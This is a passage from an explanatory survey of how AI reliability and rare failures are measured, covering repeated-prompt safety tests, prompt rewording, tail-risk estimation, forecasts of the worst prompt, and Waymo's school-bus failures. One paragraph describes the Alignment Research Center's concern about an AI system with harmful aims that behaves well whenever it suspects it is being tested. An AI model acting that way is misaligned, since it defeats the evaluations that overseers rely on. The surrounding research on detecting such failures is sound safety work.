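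### Repeating safety prompts

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested the safety of four models by giving them the same prompts repeatedly. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, and the roughly 225 prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of risky requests. Harmful answers, failures to refuse and incoherent replies all counted as failures.

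Broadwater first gave each prompt to each model three times, as an ordinary safety benchmark might, and 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. Broadwater then gave each model the same prompts up to 100 times. Some prompts that had looked safe now produced occasional failures, and on some of them the models alternated between refusing and complying. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

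Three runs are too few to detect uncommon failures reliably. A model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three runs, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. With 95% confidence, three clean runs only rule out failure rates above 63%.

Models failed even at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. In practice, small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which can depend on how busy the server is, sometimes change the choice. In a preliminary test, Gemma failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one.

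Broadwater concludes that brief tests systematically underestimate how often models fail. This goes too far if the runs are independent, as the study assumes, because errors in the failure rate measured over three runs would then average out to zero. A brief test does underestimate the number of prompts that can cause a failure. The study used only small or older models, so its rates don't describe current ones.

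### Whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable

The most thorough study of repeated runs covers more recent models. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times.

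Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as behaving the same way when conditions are the same. For whether the agent succeeds, they measure it on each task as

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and then average over tasks.

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Predictability is whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored predictability as

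1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident gets 0.99 for a task if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails.

This score combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

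Over the two years, the agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable on an overall score that combines consistency, predictability and robustness to changes. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Success remained inconsistent for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Recent models also broke fewer safety rules. The researchers scored these violations separately so that averaging would not hide rare, severe ones.

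Part of this result comes from how the study measures consistency. An agent that always fails a task scores 1, while a better version that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency can therefore stay flat even if new agents fail less often than old ones, but a user who has seen an agent succeed at a task still can't count on it succeeding again. The study is also limited to two benchmarks, one of them very small, and one way of connecting the models to tools on each.

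### Changing the wording

Running the same prompt again can't show whether a model depends on the exact wording. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models for this dependence using IFEval, a benchmark in which software can check whether a model followed the instructions. In one prompt, the model must write a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. They used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 prompts. Three rephrased the prompt, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed the requirement or the task, for example by replacing "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words". An automated check then removed faulty variants.

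The strictest measure, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine variants.

| | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95.9% | 92.1% | 58.0% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 88.9% | 41.4% |
| Original and three with an extra instruction | 86.5% | 80.0% | 33.3% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7% | 80.6% | 34.2% |
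| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% | 22.2% |

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 96.0% and passed all ten versions in 88.0% of cases. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.1% and 40.0%. Scattered mistakes alone would make the second figure lower than the first. If failures were independent, GPT-5 would have passed all ten versions in 66% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 16%. Both did better than that, so their failures were concentrated in certain cases, but Qwen3-32B still failed at least one version in 60% of cases.

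Randomness alone doesn't explain the failures. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs of the same prompt in 85.6% of cases, but all ten different versions in only 71.0%. The other three models in this comparison showed the same pattern. Some of the difference may be because a few variants are harder than the original. For example, writing around 450 words is harder than writing at least 400.

In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues changed only the word limit in the instruction, in steps of ten. For Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. These failures resemble the errors that Madan and colleagues found close to correctly classified images by moving a camera slightly, but Dong and colleagues did not need a search to find theirs.

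Training on other variants of the same prompts can reduce the problem. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's reliable@10 score from 34.8% to more than 45%, while general training in following instructions slightly lowered it. Another remedy is to generate several answers and let software choose one that meets the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. This second remedy works only where software can recognise a correct answer.

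### Adding a red herring

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested whether irrelevant information misleads models. It used 60 unpublished graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. A second version of each problem included a red herring, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain their reasoning.

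The red herring reduced the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Models that reason before answering lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

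On average, the models gave almost equally stable answers with and without the red herring, so repeating the questions would not have exposed these errors. Their explanations also remained about as coherent on average, so a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning would have missed most of the mistakes. The loss was largest, at 17.6 points, on the quarter of problems that the models had rated easiest.

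These models answered only 58.7% of the problems correctly without the red herring, so they had not really passed the original test. For a closer comparison, Akimitsu looked only at problems that a given model had solved at least half the time in the original version. Accuracy on those problems fell by 21.4 points, though some decline was likely by chance because they were selected for the model's good initial results. The study also had no version with the same amount of neutral text, so it can't separate the effect of misleading content from that of a longer problem.

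### Faulty questions and platinum benchmarks

Testers need to know that a question was sound before they blame a model for getting it wrong. When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, developers often assume that the remaining errors come from faulty questions and move on to a harder test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption for 15 popular benchmarks.

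The researchers gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as one that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, because a reliable model should be able to score 100% on them.

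Many of the apparent errors came from faulty benchmark questions. The researchers removed 26 of the 300 questions they sampled from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Faulty questions caused about half of the models' errors on that sample and about three quarters on SVAMP, a simpler set. Agent benchmarks have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents scored better on accuracy and calibration, but not reliably better on consistency.

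After the cleaning, almost every model still made real errors on almost every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. One question described somebody who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models failed to work out that "it" meant the coffee.

Some errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. In one problem, it correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then answered 738. The mistake was more common when the correct answer had few divisors, and it happened 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. Testers would be unlikely to think of division problems with prime answers as a subgroup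 to test in advance.

Vendrow and colleagues could not detect a faulty question if every model's answer matched the key. Some of their sets contain only about 100 questions. The models they tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer models may not make these particular mistakes.

### Whether any level of difficulty is free of errors

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared models' errors with how difficult people found the questions. Every model they tested made errors at every level of difficulty, so users could not avoid errors by asking only easy questions.

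Results from newer models weaken this claim. In Vendrow and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its highest effort setting, made no mistakes on the 694 questions in the four simplest arithmetic benchmarks. By the rule of three, its error rate on questions like these is probably below 0.43%. In the exhaustive multiplication tests described earlier, a model also made no errors on some ranges of numbers with the prompts tested.

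These results concern simple arithmetic and don't show that models answer easy questions reliably in general. The same o1 model made five mistakes on 195 questions like the one about the coffee, which most people would find easy. Models' difficulty ratings are also a poor guide to which questions they will get right. In Akimitsu's study, models correctly answered only about two thirds of the problems they had rated easiest, even without a red herring.

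### Whether these failures are really distribution shift

Someone who believes that failures come mainly from distribution shift could argue that retesting also shifts the distribution slightly. A set of only subsolid tumours has a different distribution from the original test, and a reworded prompt is a different input. Rabanser and colleagues treat rewording as a departure from normal conditions.

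This objection doesn't apply to repeated runs. Broadwater sent a model the same prompt 100 times, so an unfamiliar input can't explain a failure on the 60th run.

It also has little force against subgroups found within an ordinary test set. In the lung example, the subsolid tumours were already in the test, and the model's mistakes on them counted towards its 5% overall error rate. Looking at them separately doesn't change the inputs. The distribution would shift if the model were used at a hospital where half of all tumours were subsolid. Its detection rate would then fall from 95% to 83%, even though it was no worse at detecting either kind.

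Rewording is harder to classify, because nobody outside the companies can compare a prompt with a model's full training data. Dong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by measuring how predictable each prompt was to two small models, a rough indication of how familiar its wording was. If unfamiliar wording caused the failures, they should have been more common on the less predictable prompts. But predictability distinguished successes from failures only about as well as chance, scoring 0.497 for one model and 0.529 for the other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompts also differed in difficulty, which could have hidden a small effect of familiarity.

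Models may also have seen a benchmark's original prompts during training, which would make the variants less familiar than the originals. In that case, the original score would be too high, since real users don't copy their requests from IFEval. Prior exposure can't explain the red-herring results, because Akimitsu's problems were unpublished. Some distribution shift is possible there, since irrelevant details may be rarer in the textbook problems that models learn from than in real requests. But a user who includes an unnecessary detail would have no reason to think it was unlike anything the model had seen.

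## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Running a prompt 100 times reveals failures that occur a few per cent of the time, but some failures matter at far lower rates. Suppose an AI agent would delete a hospital's records on one request in 100 million. By the rule of three, developers would need 300 million random tests without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that.

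Tail risk is the probability of a harmful failure too rare to show up in an ordinary test. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, describes the problem using a model M, whose output for an input x is M(x), and a detector C, which gives 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

when this probability is far too small to measure by random sampling. D stays fixed, so distribution shift plays no part. The methods assume that testers know D or can draw from it, which is easy for a simulator and much harder for the requests of real users. They also assume a good detector, and the center says that nobody yet knows how to build one for large-scale harm.

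### Searching for failures

Testers can save a lot of effort by searching where failures are likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this on two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body, starting from a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over. The search could use only tracks and poses from the distribution the agents were meant to handle, so every failure it found was inside that distribution.

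A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent needed for all its training, would still have had a 7% chance of showing no falls.

The researchers trained a second network to predict, from the starting pose or track, whether the agent would fail. A finished agent produces almost none of the failures such a predictor needs as examples, so the researchers used records from the agent's training, when earlier versions of it failed much more often. The predictor doesn't have to estimate the failure rate accurately, as long as it ranks harder starting conditions as riskier. To search for a failure, the researchers drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one the predictor rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent failed.

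| Episodes needed to find a failure (median of five agents) | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked better than random testing, but one humanoid agent passed all of these cases and could still fall from other poses. Similarly, developers who fix every failure they know about can still have a system that fails in other cases.

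Guided search can also miss failures, because it relies on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. We also can't tell from finding a failure how common it is. A fall found after 33 guided episodes could have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate. Testers draw inputs from a new distribution, Q, which favours likely failures, and then correct for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely its input is under D compared with Q:

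P(C(M(x)) = 1) = average of [D(x)/Q(x)] × C(M(x)), for x drawn from Q.

Take the toy model from earlier that recommends a fatal dose on one of its ten questions. That question makes up 0.1% of D. Suppose the testers choose a Q that asks it half of the time. Each failure then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 100 tests, the question comes up about 50 times, and the model fails each time. The estimate is

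50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001,

which is correct. A random test of 100 questions would have a 90% chance of missing the fatal one, and it would take about 100,000 random questions to get an equally accurate estimate.

The estimate is right on average for any Q that can produce every failing input, but a badly chosen Q makes it unreliable. Suppose the model also fails on one of the nine common questions, which raises the true failure rate to 11.2%. The testers are sure that the model handles this question well, so they choose a Q that asks it once in 10,000 draws. With 99% probability, 100 tests would never include the question, and the testers would then report a failure rate of about 0.1%.

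Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to build Q. They proved that the best Q samples each starting condition x in proportion to D(x) times the square root of its failure probability. The square root spreads the tests more evenly across conditions. If two poses are equally common, and the agent always falls from one and falls from the other 1% of the time, Q samples the first ten times as often as the second. Without the square root, it would be 100 times as often.

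Importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, and random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the figures were 750 and 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those in the search for failures, which can stop at the first one, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

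A good estimate also helps developers choose between models. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so testers could not rank them. With importance sampling, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked using random testing.

### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling doesn't help if testers can't find a single failing input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a particular string, but the string's probability is easy to estimate. The outputs behave like random strings, so each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

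The Alignment Research Center is concerned about a more dangerous version of this, an AI system with harmful aims that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Such a system would occasionally fail to recognize a test and misbehave, but perhaps so rarely that testers would never see it.

The center therefore wants to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure. Suppose the detector flags an action only if 20 internal features of the model are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

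(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰,

and nobody had to find a catastrophic input to calculate it. The assumption of independence carries a lot of weight here. If the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

One way to do this calculation is to follow the distribution of inputs through the network. A network processes an input in stages, called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. Starting from D, the method approximates the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that to approximate the second layer's, and continues to the output. The simplest version assumes that each layer's activations follow a bell curve in many dimensions.

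The center uses an example to explain why this can go badly wrong. A network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But a method that has lost the record of how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips, and estimates the probability of a match at 50%.

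Wu and Hilton compared this general approach with importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model ranking one particular rare token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions. To get reference values, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

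They tested two forms of importance sampling. One makes tokens more common in the input if the model's gradients suggest they raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing them a little at a time. They also tested two methods based on activations. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other collects the final activations from many inputs and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then treats the two as independent and combines every part with every remainder, so 10,000 real activations give 100 million artificial ones.

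Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation methods, and both did better than random sampling.

### When underestimates cost more than overestimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the methods on the same models and distributions, using target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which avoids estimates of zero. A developer who needs the estimate doesn't have the true probabilities, so Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, both forms of importance sampling often found no input that produced the target token and gave an estimate of zero. The method that recombines activations never estimated zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially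 for the rarest tokens.

Another method breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. If each stage has a one in ten chance, nine stages give a probability of 10⁻⁹. The method starts with a population of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It keeps those closest to producing the target token and replaces the rest with copies of the survivors. It then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes them below the cutoff for survival. It repeats this until the activations produce the token, then estimates the probability by multiplying together the fractions that survived each stage.

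Which method came out best depended on how the researchers penalised errors. One penalty they used is the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate p and the true probability q, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Another is the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, which is much harsher on underestimates:

| Estimate | Squared error in base-10 logarithms | Itakura–Saito loss |
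|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 4 | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 1 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 94.4 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite |

The new method had lower squared error than the recombination method on all three models. The recombination method did better on the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone deciding whether a system could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the recombination method, but false alarms would be a bigger problem for someone dividing a limited number of auditors among many possible failures.

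The rarest reference values are uncertain. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ happens only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured frequency is typically off by about half. The new method may also count activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu say its estimates are diagnostic evidence that should be checked against real inputs, but don't certify a model as safe.

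### Progress on random networks

The Alignment Research Center has since found a case in which calculation is more efficient than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Its method also works through the network layer by layer, but in addition to the averages of the activations and how they vary together, it tracks higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure how the activations depart from a bell curve.

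For a network of fixed depth with n units per layer, the computation needed to reach a small error ε grows like n/ε² with this method and like n²/ε² with random sampling. The proof covers one class of activation functions, but the advantage also appeared in experiments with a more standard kind. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

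The method's advantage over random sampling grew as the events became rarer. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes came within 30% of a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N, using about as much arithmetic as N random samples. There is a 99% chance that the event would not appear in N random samples.

These networks are untrained and do nothing useful. In a trained network, particular higher-order statistics can become important, and the method cannot identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The center would consider matching random sampling on that model a major breakthrough, and frontier models have billions or trillions of parameters.

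In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's returning executive director gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake human researchers. The director also points out that nobody can use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve a type of maths problem, though anyone can measure that rate by running the model.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

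Wu and Hilton's models always output the most likely token, so only the input was random. When a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, a prompt it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in thousands of attempts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests that contained no tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

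Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so the researchers applied importance sampling to the answers. They made an altered copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which made harmful answers more common. They collected answers from the copy and weighted each one by

(probability that the original gives this answer) / (probability that the copy gives it).

If the copy gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the original would give it once in 10 million, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. To keep these weights from becoming extreme, the researchers could mix the copy's word choices with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words.

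The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

Because these estimates take less compute, Angell and colleagues could examine how much the wording of a request matters. For 309 of the requests, they had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases each. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in eight million for the original wording to 28% for the worst paraphrase. Brute-force sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner, but it can't confirm the lowest estimates, since 10,000 samples would almost never include an event with a probability of one in eight million.

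The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful. The researchers tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Since the risk varies so much between prompts, developers need to know how high it will be on the worst prompt in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this from a much smaller test in which no failures occurred.

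The forecast starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both got a safe answer may have very different values of p, such as one in a billion and one in 200, and the forecast uses this difference.

The researchers convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

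log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Statistical theory gives some support for this. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of only three types of distribution, and the straight line corresponds to the type called Gumbel.

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n prompts. By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives

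−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints the last line with the wrong sign in front of b.) To make a forecast, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, read off Q(n) for the planned number of uses, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the fitted line has a = −3 and b = −12. The forecasts are then:

| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
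|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 58% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that, among a million prompts, at least one will probably produce a failure more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using generated prompts that asked for dangerous information about 19 substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell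 curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes a single run of the model, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. A smaller test sampled answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such an answer would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues' method could reduce the computation such tests need. Applied to 30% of their paraphrases, it predicted the worst-case risk on the remaining 70% well.

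Risk also comes from many prompts that are each unlikely to cause harm. If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Their experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses would have to extrapolate by six.

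### When the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt

The forecast can fail even if test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model much more likely to misbehave. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a million uses will include about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them describes only how the model handles those.

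In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum prove that leaving out a kind of high-risk prompt pushes the forecast below the true value. They separate this from two other sources of error. The first is that the ten highest scores depend partly on luck, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. The second is that the true scores may follow a curve instead of a line. The forecast will be too low if they rise faster than the line and too high if they rise more slowly.

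They then tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The unwanted behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse examples, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by a factor of about 60. A curved tail can also make forecasts too low, so the result doesn't prove that missing kinds of prompt were the cause. It does show that forecasts can be too low on natural prompts when the test and deployment sets are split at random.

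A larger test might include the missing kind of failure, but there could always be a rarer one. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help either.

### Training a model to make the forecast accurate

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of prompts at random into a small set that represents the test and a large set that represents deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

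A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, since a forecast that is too low becomes accurate if the ordinary prompts get riskier. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a prompt's score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

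The first experiment tested this in a password game, in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The second experiment used an agent that crossed a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps, and the rest had none.

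| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error, password game | Reduction in squared forecast error, grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, model unchanged | Less than 6 times | 6 times |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk or improve performance | Less than 6 times | 15 times |
| The same, with a corrected forecast | Less than 6 times | 26 times |
| Training for an accurate forecast | 60 times | 14 times |
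| The same, with a corrected forecast | 75 times | 52 times |

In the password game, the new training was far better than the alternatives, and it lowered the highest probability of a leak about as much as ordinary safety training. On the grid, it beat ordinary training only when the researchers also corrected the forecast.

Training against a score can make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password in later tokens. To check this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before this training and in none afterward.

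The toxic prompts were harder, and the first attempts at training ruined the models' replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The researchers trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the new sets contained only kinds of prompt that had appeared in training. The method also needs deployment-sized training sets that include the rare, risky prompts. A developer who has never come across a kind of dangerous prompt can't include it in those sets, and the experiments provide no evidence that training on other kinds would make its effects predictable.

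## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Developers may learn about a rare kind of failure only after release, through reports from a regulator, a customer or a judge. These reports prove that the failure happens in real use. They seldom record how often the system handled the same situation correctly, and outsiders can't compare the failing input with the training data.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

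Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025, one of them came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this one incident, which the agency had learned about from the media. But Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

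According to Waymo's recall notice (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), its taxis have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the taxis predict what other road users will do. After that, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

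Waymo said it believed the update had made its taxis better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It refused Texas officials' request to suspend service around schools. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, when Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times. By late January 2026 the district's count was 23, and Education Week (2026) reported that violations had continued after the recall.

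In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

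The update may still have reduced violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the new inquiry. Even if violations per week had fallen by two thirds, more than half of the total would have come after the update, assuming the taxis met school buses equally often throughout. The growth of Waymo's fleet would raise that share further.

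### Whether the buses were unfamiliar

School buses are ordinary road users, and Waymo had designed its software to account for them. In the failures Waymo described, the taxi was already stopping for the bus but then drove on. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release. If that is right, a change in the software caused the failures, and the buses were as familiar as before.

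A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi then sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

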